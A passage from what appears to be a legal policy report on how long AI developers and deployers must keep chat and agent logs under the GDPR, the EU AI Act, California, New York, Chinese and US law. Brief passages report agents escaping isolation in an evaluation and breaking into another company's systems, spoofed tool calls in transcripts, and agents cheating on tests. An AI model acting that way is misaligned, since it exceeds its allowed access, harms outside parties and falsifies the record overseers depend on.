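One compromise is de-identification. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a developer that made its chats truly anonymous could keep the text indefinitely. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October, data is anonymous if no one could isolate one person's record, link it with other data about that person, or infer facts about them. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis and may turn out to be personal.

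Long chats are likely to be hard to make anonymous. The Board warns that re-identification tends to work best on individual records with many attributes and fine detail, and a conversation about someone's life fits that description. Software can easily remove a name and a phone number, but "the only head teacher on the island, back at work after a stroke" contains neither and still identifies one person. In 2006, AOL published some 20 million search queries with numbers in place of user names, and reporters at *The New York Times* traced one of the numbers to a widow in Georgia by reading her searches.

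A developer can also mask the island and the stroke, but the compromise then starts to damage the evidence. In the Lyon chat, the kidney disease helps to identify the woman, and it is also why the advice was dangerous. If the developer masks it, an investigator sees only a chatbot recommending an ordinary painkiller.

Whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A university that receives masked chats may be unable to identify anyone, while the developer that kept the originals can easily do so. The EDPB notes that anonymising a copy while keeping the original does not help meet the storage limitation requirement. A processor handling chats on a bank's behalf can't claim they are anonymous just because it doesn't know the bank's customers, since the test is whether the bank can identify them.

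The Board's survey on erasure suggests that many organisations get anonymisation wrong. Controllers commonly anonymised data instead of deleting it, but some only masked part of it or replaced names with codes, and neither method satisfies a request for erasure. Some large controllers used weaker methods than some mid-sized ones. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) advises organisations to reassess anonymised data periodically, because AI and re-identification techniques keep improving. Chats that Anthropic de-identifies for training today could still be in storage in five years, when tools for identifying their authors will probably be better.

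### Keeping totals instead of transcripts

A developer could delete the text and keep only statistics. It might record that its chatbot answered 40,000 questions about painkillers in March and that a classifier marked 60 answers as possibly dangerous. If the classifier had marked only 10 in February, the developer would know to look for a change in the model. Such totals reveal little about any one person if the groups are large enough.

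The woman in Lyon can't use the totals to show that hers was one of the 60, and nobody can check whether the classifier was right about the other 59. Someone also has to choose the categories in advance. If a developer counts dangerous medical answers but not excessive flattery, the totals won't show that a model has started flattering its users excessively, and the developer can't recount once the transcripts are gone.

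### Keeping a sample

Sampling avoids that difficulty because it preserves whole conversations. If a developer keeps a random share p of its chats, and a fault affects k of them, the chance that at least one affected chat survives is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the developer keeps 1% of chats, a fault that affected 300 chats has about a 95% chance of appearing in at least one that was kept. The chance falls to about 18% if the fault affected 20 chats, and to 1% if it affected only one. Sampling therefore usually preserves evidence of common faults, which people would probably have noticed anyway, but usually misses rare accidents.

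Sampling also breaks up sequences. If an attacker sends 200 variations of a forbidden prompt and individual requests are sampled at 1%, the developer will keep two of them on average. In about 40% of cases it will keep fewer than two, which leaves nothing to compare. Sampling 1% of accounts instead would preserve the full sequence for 1% of attackers and nothing for the rest. Sampling action logs has the same problem, because one tool call out of a hundred is rarely enough to explain why an agent deleted a file.

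Developers can improve the odds by keeping a larger share of the chats that look risky, but the sample then depends on a classifier recognising the risk, and a misuse classifier might miss the painkiller advice. Deleting the other 99% of chats gives no extra privacy to the people whose chats are kept. Their transcripts are still personal data, so they can ask the developer to erase them.

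## Record-keeping duties under the EU AI Act

The GDPR mostly gives companies reasons to delete logs, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires some companies to keep them. Its logging rules cover only high-risk AI systems. These fall into two groups: uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and regulated products, such as medical devices. After a postponement in July 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

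### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 is a rule about design. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
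- the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

According to the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, a hospital's logs might reveal that its triage tool performs worse during busy night shifts, and a bank's logs might reveal that staff approve every credit recommendation without considering it. Both are patterns across many cases. The purposes in Article 12 do not include helping one injured person prove what a system told her, although the same log may also help her do that.

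The Act prescribes specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the police arrest the wrong man, an investigator can find out which image matched and who confirmed it. The required fields do not include the software version, the system's confidence in the match or images that matched nobody. Without those images, the log may not help to explain why the system missed a wanted man, but leaving them out protects the privacy of everyone else who walked past the camera.

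For other high-risk uses, the provider largely decides which events are relevant. A hiring tool might record that it gave an applicant 41 points out of 100 at 10:14, but leave out the text it scored. The employer could see how scores changed over the year, but not why this applicant got 41. An authority could object that such a log records too little for the purposes in Article 12, though it would have no list of required fields to cite.

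The choice of fields matters more for agents because they do so many different things. *Agentic process evidence*, by two employees of the software company JFrog, proposes logging each agent session as completely as the harness can, including prompts, written reasoning and the results of tool calls. But it requires only a session identifier, the harness's name and version, and at least one timestamped event. Naming the model is optional, so even a format designed for accountability would accept a log that doesn't show which model acted.

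### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards could narrow the provider's choice. Under Article 40 of the Act, if a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 24970, the main international standard on the subject, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage. That month ISO listed it as under publication, with remaining production steps that take up to seven weeks. The German standards body DIN refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026.

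The ISO standard can create the presumption under the AI Act only after Europe's standards bodies adopt their own version. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gives June 2027 as the publication date for that version. The same bodies are also drafting a separate European standard on logging, aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* page shows that this draft went out for comment in May 2026 and is due for publication in May 2027. If both dates hold, providers will have about six months to adapt their systems before the first logging duties start. Until then, providers can use the drafts as a guide, but following them gives no legal protection.

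### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the period must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and last at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial law already requires. Article 26(6) doesn't specify when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they run from the date of each entry, which would let a company delete the oldest entries as it adds new ones.

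Six months of logs may be too little for a small employer to notice discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool passes 20% of applicants in general but only 10% of those over 55, and five people over 55 apply each month. After six months, the log covers 30 of them, and the tool has passed three instead of the expected six. If the tool were fair, a result that low would still occur about 12% of the time, so the employer could reasonably attribute it to chance. After two years, the log covers 120 older applicants, and the tool has passed 12 instead of the expected 24. A fair tool would pass so few less than 1% of the time.

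One purpose of logging is to identify risks to fundamental rights, so this employer would struggle to argue that six months is appropriate. But the employer chooses the period unless an authority objects, and any lawsuit by rejected applicants would be against that same employer.

Article 18 sets a much longer period for documents. A provider must keep its technical documentation, its quality-management documents and its declaration that the system complies with the Act for ten years after putting the system on the market. This list does not include logs, so in the third year an authority can still read how the provider designed and tested a hiring tool, but it may find no record of how the tool scored anyone in the first.

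Privacy explains part of the difference, because design documents contain personal details about few people. But the six-month minimum is also short compared with the time regulators have to act on infringements that the logs might prove. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine.

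### Access, incidents and fines

Article 21 requires a provider to give authorities access to the automatic logs under its control when they make a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. Neither duty gives an injured person a right to the logs. For most of the listed uses, Article 86 lets a person affected by a significant decision ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it, but the deployer can answer without handing over the log. That person can separately request their own personal data under the GDPR.

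A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

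The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects the system and doesn't mention the logs, and Article 73 doesn't expressly require the provider to suspend deletion. However, a provider that let relevant logs expire during the investigation would find it hard to show that it had investigated properly.

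Under Article 99(4), a company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer, including the duty to keep logs, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to companies just above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. One of these with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million. Some papers give a much higher maximum, such as the 7% of turnover or €35 million in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), but that maximum is for practices the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring.

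Companies may also find it hard to prove that they kept the logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention as a common gap in deployers' preparations.

### Which systems the 2026 amendment delays or spares

The amendment is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Without it, the logging duties for listed uses would have started on 2 August 2026. The lawmakers said they delayed the duties partly because technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. They did not change the start date of Article 73, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems also start in December 2027.

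Systems on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards without any logging duty. AI software changes often, so many of these exemptions may not last long. But the provider will usually be the first to judge whether an update is significant, and it has a reason to call it minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

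The European Parliament and Council also moved machinery out of the main rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The articles it must reflect include Article 19 but not Article 26. Manufacturers of AI-controlled machines can therefore expect a duty to keep the logs under their control, but the factories that use the machines may have no such duty, even if the logs are stored there.

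For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit some of the provider's duties where existing safety law gives equal or better protection. These duties include recording events, keeping logs and giving authorities access to the logs. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which duties to limit.

### A hiring tool in month seven

Suppose a haulage company in Antwerp buys a CV-screening tool that first went on sale in January 2028 and installs it on its own servers. In March 2028, the tool gives a driver a low score and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The company had to tell the driver that it was using the tool. Seven months later, the company wants to clear its storage.

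| Record | Who holds it | Minimum under the AI Act | Month seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's log, with the score, the time and the recruiter's decision | The company, as deployer | Six months | The company may delete it if six months suits the tool's purpose and no other duty applies |
| Automatic error logs that the tool sends back to its maker | The provider | Six months | The provider may delete them on the same conditions |
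| Technical documentation | The provider | Ten years after the tool went on sale | The provider must keep it |
| The recruiter's handwritten notes | The company | None | Privacy and employment law decide |

The company might have to keep the log for longer than six months if an authority has asked for it, if the company expects a lawsuit or if another statute sets a longer period. Otherwise, once the six-month minimum has passed, the company can no longer use it to justify keeping the driver's data, and storage limitation under the GDPR gives it a reason to delete the log promptly. The company could still argue that it needs a longer record to check for discrimination, but a cautious company may prefer to delete the log, which would make six months the maximum in practice.

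In November the driver reads that the tool marks down people who have taken long sick leave. He asks the company to explain the tool's role in his rejection. By then the company may lawfully have deleted his score, and the provider never had it, because the tool ran on the company's servers. The provider can still produce the technical documentation, which may show that the tool considers gaps in employment, but not how the driver's own gap affected his score.

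The provider is also the only party with many customers, so it is in the best position to notice if the same group does badly across all of them. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse relevant data about how its systems perform after sale, and some of that data may come from deployers. But Article 19 doesn't require it to keep logs stored on a customer's servers.

### Logs that nobody has to keep

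If the hiring tool instead sends each CV to a model hosted by an outside developer, the six-month minimum doesn't cover the developer's copy of the prompts and replies, because the developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the tool. OpenAI, for example, could delete its copy on its usual 30-day schedule. These logs aren't under the haulage company's control in any useful sense, because it can't order OpenAI to keep them.

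The Act doesn't define control. If the haulage company rents storage from a cloud host that follows its instructions, the logs there are probably still under the company's control, even though the host is the custodian. Where the tool uses an outside model, Article 25(4) partly helps by requiring the tool's provider and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. They could agree to keep logs for longer, but the article doesn't require this. It is safer for the provider to design the tool to save its own copy of every prompt and reply.

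When an agent runs on someone's own computer, there may also be a log that no one has a legal duty to keep. Zhang argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider that controls the log, and that a person running an agent at home is provider, deployer and overseer at once. This is partly right. If a company sold the agent as a high-risk system, that company is still the provider and must build in the ability to record events. But it has no duty to keep logs it doesn't control, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

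Zhang's solution is software on the user's machine that records every action in a tamper-evident log, which the agent cannot alter. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full administrative access can still alter it. That matters little if the log is for her own use, but it makes the log less convincing as evidence in a dispute with the agent's developer.

### Two laws that defer to each other

The six-month minimum applies "unless provided otherwise in applicable Union or national law", particularly data-protection law. Lawyers can read this exception as allowing other laws to shorten or lengthen the period, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* says only that other laws may set a "different" period. But a company that keeps a log for five years also meets the six-month minimum, so a law requiring a longer period doesn't conflict with it. The exception therefore has most effect if it allows other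 laws to shorten the period.

Article 26(10) of the Act, for example, cuts storage short. If the police search recorded footage for a suspect's face and a judge then refuses to authorise the search, the police must delete the personal data linked to it, even if the data is in a log that they would otherwise keep for six months.

The GDPR is harder to apply because it sets no specific retention periods, and because it and the AI Act each make an exception for the other. The right to erasure does not cover logs that the AI Act requires companies to keep, but that requirement does not apply where it conflicts with data-protection law. A company can therefore cite the AI Act to justify keeping a log, or data-protection law to justify deleting it after three months.

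I think the six-month minimum normally stands despite the GDPR's general preference for deletion. Otherwise, it would mean little for logs that contain personal data, which include nearly every log of a hiring or credit decision. datenschutz notizen reads the minimum as support for a company's claim that it needs the data for that long, though the company must still consider the particular data involved. But the Omnibus kept a clause saying that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR, apart from two specific exceptions. Courts haven't had a chance to settle the question because the duty hasn't started.

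### Ordinary chatbots and internal agents

Most conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini fall outside these rules because a general assistant is not one of the listed uses. These include many that people would most want to investigate, such as those in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or recommends a dangerous drug. The boundary is unsettled, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft in July 2026.

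A company can make an ordinary chatbot subject to the rules by using it for a listed purpose. If the haulage company replaces the hiring tool with a general chatbot to rank applicants, Article 25 may make the company the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The company would then need automatic logs from a product that wasn't designed for hiring. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's developer doesn't have to hand over documentation or help the company comply if the developer has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

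Developers' internal agents mostly fall outside these duties too. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and writing a developer's own code is not one of its listed high-risk uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Agentic process evidence*, outside reviewers later found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They could check this because OpenAI still had the transcripts. The Act's logging duties for high-risk systems would not have required OpenAI to keep them, even if those duties had already started.

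### What the rules for general-purpose models add

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and has applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires a model's developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires developers of the most powerful models to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. Neither article sets a retention period for users' conversations.

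Developers can show how they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Meta announced that month that it would not sign. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Those with the most powerful models also agree to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years after the incident or the date they document the information, whichever is later.

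The incident file is the closest these rules come to preserving chat logs. It should include an analysis of the cause, with the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them. If a chatbot helps someone attack a power station, the relevant conversation could therefore be kept for five years, while ordinary chats disappear after the user deletes them. But the signatory has to learn of the incident while the conversation still exists, because the code doesn't require it to store all conversations in case one is later linked to an incident.

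The AI Office can also stop some companies from deleting logs. It generally supervises a product when the same company develops both the product and the model it is built on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order such a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. This power also covers systems that are not high-risk, so the AI Office could order a company to keep an ordinary chatbot's logs if it were examining, for example, whether the chatbot manipulates users in a way the Act prohibits.

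A company that ignores the order faces the same maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for some violations, such as refusing an inspection, but the list doesn't expressly include deleting data under a retention order. Daily penalties would make little sense for deletion anyway, since paying them cannot bring the data back. The order also cannot preserve chats that expired before the AI Office learned of the problem.

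## Retention duties under other laws and by order of regulators

If the driver in Antwerp had applied for a job in California, the employer would have had to keep the data on his rejection for four years instead of six months. The California rule is a standing duty, which covers a whole class of records from the day a company creates them. Authorities can also order or ask one company to stop deleting particular records (a targeted hold), usually before anyone outside the company has read them.

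### Hiring records in California

California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated decisions since 1 October 2025. Employers and other covered organisations must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The law firm Reed Smith's *California Civil Rights Council makes final revisions to regulations* also lists job applications, personnel files and selection criteria among the records.

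Requiring employers to keep selection criteria is useful because a log that complies with the EU's AI Act might hold only the candidate's score. If a recruiter tells a chatbot to prefer candidates without career breaks, that instruction looks like a selection criterion, so the employer should keep it.

Four years is also longer than the three years a worker in California normally has to file a discrimination complaint with the state, so the records should still exist when she files. Once the employer has notice of the complaint, section 12946 of the state's Government Code requires it to keep the relevant records until the case is over, even if that takes longer than four years.

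Like the AI Act's minimum, the duty doesn't cover an outside model developer's copy. If a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and saves only the ranking, the employer has failed to keep its records, but the applicant may still lack the evidence. The rule also covers only employment, so it doesn't help a tenant rejected by a similar tool.

### What frontier developers must keep

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers themselves. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison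 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to keep interaction logs or action logs. SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of the documents it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must then keep the unredacted information for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The current form of the RAISE Act has the same rule (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

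Suppose a developer tests whether its model will help make a nerve agent. It runs 200 trials and publishes a summary, but blacks out the number of trials in which the model came close to helping. The developer must keep that number for five years but could delete all the transcripts the next day. If it had published the number, neither law would require it to keep anything.

Incident reports also require little detail. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, and to New York within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The states' reporting forms will cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither law requires the developer to attach the logs or stop deleting them.

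Many agent incidents would not qualify in any case. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside all three categories.

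The fines don't expressly cover failing to keep the unredacted information either. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

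The framework can protect logs indirectly. It must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a large developer promised in that description to keep the logs of every such incident for two years, deleting them sooner would break the framework and expose the developer to a fine. But the developer's lawyers would probably advise against making the promise, and because the developer writes the framework, it can remove the promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

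New York's regulators could add to these duties. The RAISE Act lets the new office that administers it consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. If the office required developers to submit the relevant logs, a copy would exist outside the company. The provision doesn't mention a storage period, so a rule that only required developers to keep logs for two years would be easier to challenge than a reporting requirement.

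### The test records New York first asked for

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act, originally went further by requiring large developers to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Breaking this duty could cost up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that.

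The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed an amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article, removing the duty to keep test records and lowering the fines. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the original as in force from 19 March, so the duty may have been in force for eight days.

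Even the original covered the test and its results, but not necessarily the logs. A developer could have kept the questions, settings and final scores, enough for another laboratory to rerun the test, and still have deleted the transcripts. A rerun produces a new transcript, and the model may not repeat what it did the first time. If an agent cheats in one run out of 50, someone who repeats the test 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing it cheat. Reading the original transcripts could reveal the cheating directly.

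Detailed instructions for testing a model on biological weapons would be dangerous if stolen, which is a reasonable argument against keeping such records. That danger justifies strict security and limits on who can read them. It is a weaker reason to let developers delete them, because the people who most need to check a test of dangerous abilities can't do so from a published summary.

### China's rule for network logs

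Article 23 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to monitor and record "network operational status and cybersecurity incidents" and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The quotation is from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that runs a chatbot in mainland China would ordinarily count as a network operator.

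China's minimum retention period is the same as the EU AI Act's, but China requires the logs for a different purpose, network security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* describes the records as "security logs". They might show that a user connected at 21:04 and that the server failed six minutes later. The legal provision doesn't clearly require the operator to keep what the user asked or what the chatbot answered, so if a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, the only surviving record could be of her connection.

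The rule is more useful when an agent attacks someone. A break-in is a cybersecurity incident, and a victim that operates a network in China must keep its own logs of it. An investigator could compare those logs with the agent developer's account, which would help if the developer's records are incomplete or false.

Keeping logs also carries a political risk in China. Operators must help the police and state security agencies with national security work and criminal investigations. Operators of services such as instant messaging and online publishing must also verify users' real identities. The same law forbids people to use networks to incite "subversion of state power", so the police could find dissidents using the same logs that help explain a system's faults.

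An amended version of the law, with higher fines, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Greenberg Traurig explains that under the original version, an operator that failed to keep its logs first faced a warning and an order to correct the problem. Since the operator couldn't restore logs it had already deleted, it could only comply by keeping logs from then on.

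The table sets out these standing duties.

| Law | Who is bound | Records covered | Minimum period | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment rules | Employers and other covered organisations | Employment records, including selection criteria and automated-decision data | Four years | The state's Civil Rights Department, when it investigates a complaint |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Information blacked out of published safety documents | Five years | The act creates no right to inspect |
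| RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developers | The same as SB 53 | Five years | The act creates no right to inspect |
| RAISE Act, original version | Large developers | Full safety protocol; tests and results | While the model is deployed, plus five years | State authorities could ask for the protocol, but the act gave no such right for test records |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Logs of network operation and security incidents | Six months | Operators must assist police and state security agencies |

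SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the longest retention periods now in force or due to start, but they may preserve the least material. Keeping a few redacted lines for five years is of little help to an investigator who needs the underlying conversation.

### Preservation requests in the United States

Section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act lets a US government agency require a service provider to preserve records and other evidence it already has while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must preserve them for 90 days, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. The provider doesn't have to hand anything over at this stage.

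For example, if the police learn on Monday that a man discussed a planned attack with a chatbot, they can ask the developer that day to preserve the conversation. If he deletes it on Tuesday, the developer should still have the preserved copy. The police can then spend the next few weeks persuading a judge to let them read it.

Congress wrote the Act in 1986, and it applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services. A public chatbot plausibly counts as a remote computing service, which the Act defines as storage or processing offered to the public over a network. The definition fits less well for an agent that a developer runs only inside the company, since nobody outside uses it as a service. Investigators might need a subpoena or another power to get that agent's action logs.

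The section sets no penalty for ignoring a request. A company that deliberately destroyed records to obstruct a federal investigation could still be prosecuted under a separate criminal law that carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. If an employee forgot to turn off a routine deletion program and it erased the chat, prosecutors would find intent much harder to prove.

Requests take little effort and need no judge's approval, so investigators have a reason to send them early and often. A company may therefore keep, without a user's knowledge, a private conversation she has deleted, even if the agency never obtains permission to read it. The 90-day limit reduces that harm, but it also allows the company to resume deletion if investigators work slowly and the request lapses.

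### Holds in Europe and Britain

In January 2026 a spokesman for the European Commission said the Commission had ordered X, the social network, to keep its internal documents and data on the chatbot Grok until the end of the year. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The order barred X from deleting the evidence while the Commission decided what to do. It extended a January 2025 order about the algorithms that choose what X's users see.

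The Commission's power comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The power covers documents needed to assess whether a very large platform or search engine is complying with that law. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring such an order, a lower limit than for ignoring a retention order from the AI Office. The order covered Grok because Grok was built into X, so the power would be harder to use against a standalone chatbot that the Commission hadn't designated as a very large service.

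This hold covered far more than a typical American request. Internal documents can show who knew about the images and why the company released the feature, and interaction logs don't record either. But an order to keep everything related to Grok may also require the company to keep the prompts of people who did nothing wrong.

In Britain, online services can be required to keep data about a child's use of them after the child dies. Under changes Parliament made to the Online Safety Act in 2025, a coroner can notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, which then tells the relevant services to keep the data for a year. Ofcom can extend that period. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

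As it stood in 2025, the Act mainly regulated search engines and services on which users share content with each other. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, but one that answers only from its own model did not clearly fit either category. Parents may also not know which chatbot their child used, or that the child used one at all, so the coroner may not know which service to ask about.

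### Guessing early or arriving late

Lawmakers writing a standing retention duty have to guess which records will matter. California's employment regulators had an easier task because they knew what a hiring dispute looks like. SB 53 addresses catastrophes and covers safety documents, while China's lawmakers focused on network security. None of these duties clearly covers a chat in which a model encourages a suicidal teenager.

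An authority issuing a hold has to guess less, because it already knows something about what went wrong, but by then the evidence may be gone. Suppose an agent leaks a few customer files every day from 1 March to 31 May, and a regulator orders a hold on 1 June. If the developer deletes action logs after 30 days, the hold saves the logs from the last 30 days of the leak. The logs from the other 62 days are lost, including those from the first day, which might have shown what changed. If a law had required six months of storage, the hold would have saved the logs from all 92 days.

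The developer usually learns of a fault before the authorities do, which lengthens the delay. If a developer discovers an incident on the day it happens and takes the full 15 days to tell California, half of a 30-day retention period has passed. The state would then have about two weeks to read the report, decide that it needed the logs and find a legal power to have them preserved. If a customer has zero data retention, there may be no logs to preserve.

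A well-defined hold protects privacy better than a standing duty to keep logs. An order to keep one agent's logs for three months affects few people, while a standing duty affects everyone whose data the company records. Deletion is also harder to excuse under a hold, because the company has been told exactly what to keep.

The case for a standing duty to keep logs is strongest when victims can't see the harm, because nobody asks for a hold on records of a fault they haven't noticed. In the earlier hiring tool example, California's four-year requirement would preserve the results of 240 applicants aged over 55, instead of just 30 such applicants, which makes it much easier to tell bias from chance.

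## The 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

Like a regulator, anyone who sues a company in the United States can stop it from deleting records. The company's duty to keep evidence usually begins before any judge hears of the dispute.

### Litigation holds and Rule 37(e)

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must suspend routine deletion of the relevant records. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. Suppose a user tells a developer that its chatbot's advice put him in hospital and that he has hired a lawyer. The developer must then keep his chats, even if its own policy would delete them the following week.

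The hold doesn't cover everything the company has. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an influential 2003 ruling, a federal court in New York held that a company need not keep "every e-mail or electronic document". The limit is proportionality, meaning a judge weighs how much the evidence could help decide the case against the cost and other burdens of keeping it. The judge also considers how much is at stake and which side has access to the records. Keeping the Ohio man's chats costs little, and his claim depends on them. If he demanded that the developer keep every user's chats about medicine, he would have to explain what those chats would add to his case.

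Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when electronic records disappear anyway. It applies only if the company should have kept the records and lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps, and if nobody can restore or replace them. The consequences then depend on the company's state of mind:

- If the company was careless and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the loss.
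- If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it.

A footnote in OpenAI's brief of 23 May 2025 combines these, listing both harm and intent as things its opponents would have to prove before a judge could impose sanctions. Under the rule, harm alone is enough for the milder measures. The difference matters for AI logs because a developer that leaves a 30-day deletion timer running can usually deny intent. The injured person can then get only measures that cure the harm, which may not be possible if the lost chat was the one that proved the case.

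A preservation order avoids much of this argument because the judge specifies in advance what a party must keep. OpenAI's letter of 14 May 2025 cites two New York rulings on when judges should grant one. Under those rulings, the party asking must show that the records at risk are relevant, and there should normally be a "substantial basis" for believing that keeping them would serve a useful purpose.

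### From refusal to order

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting later brought similar suits. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT gave users copies of those articles. The second claim made users' chats evidence, because a chat in which ChatGPT reproduces an article could be a copyright infringement.

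On 13 January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all user conversations. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case for District Judge Sidney Stein, heard both sides on 22 January. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" and told the parties to discuss the privacy and technical problems. But she asked OpenAI whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and what legal obstacle prevented this.

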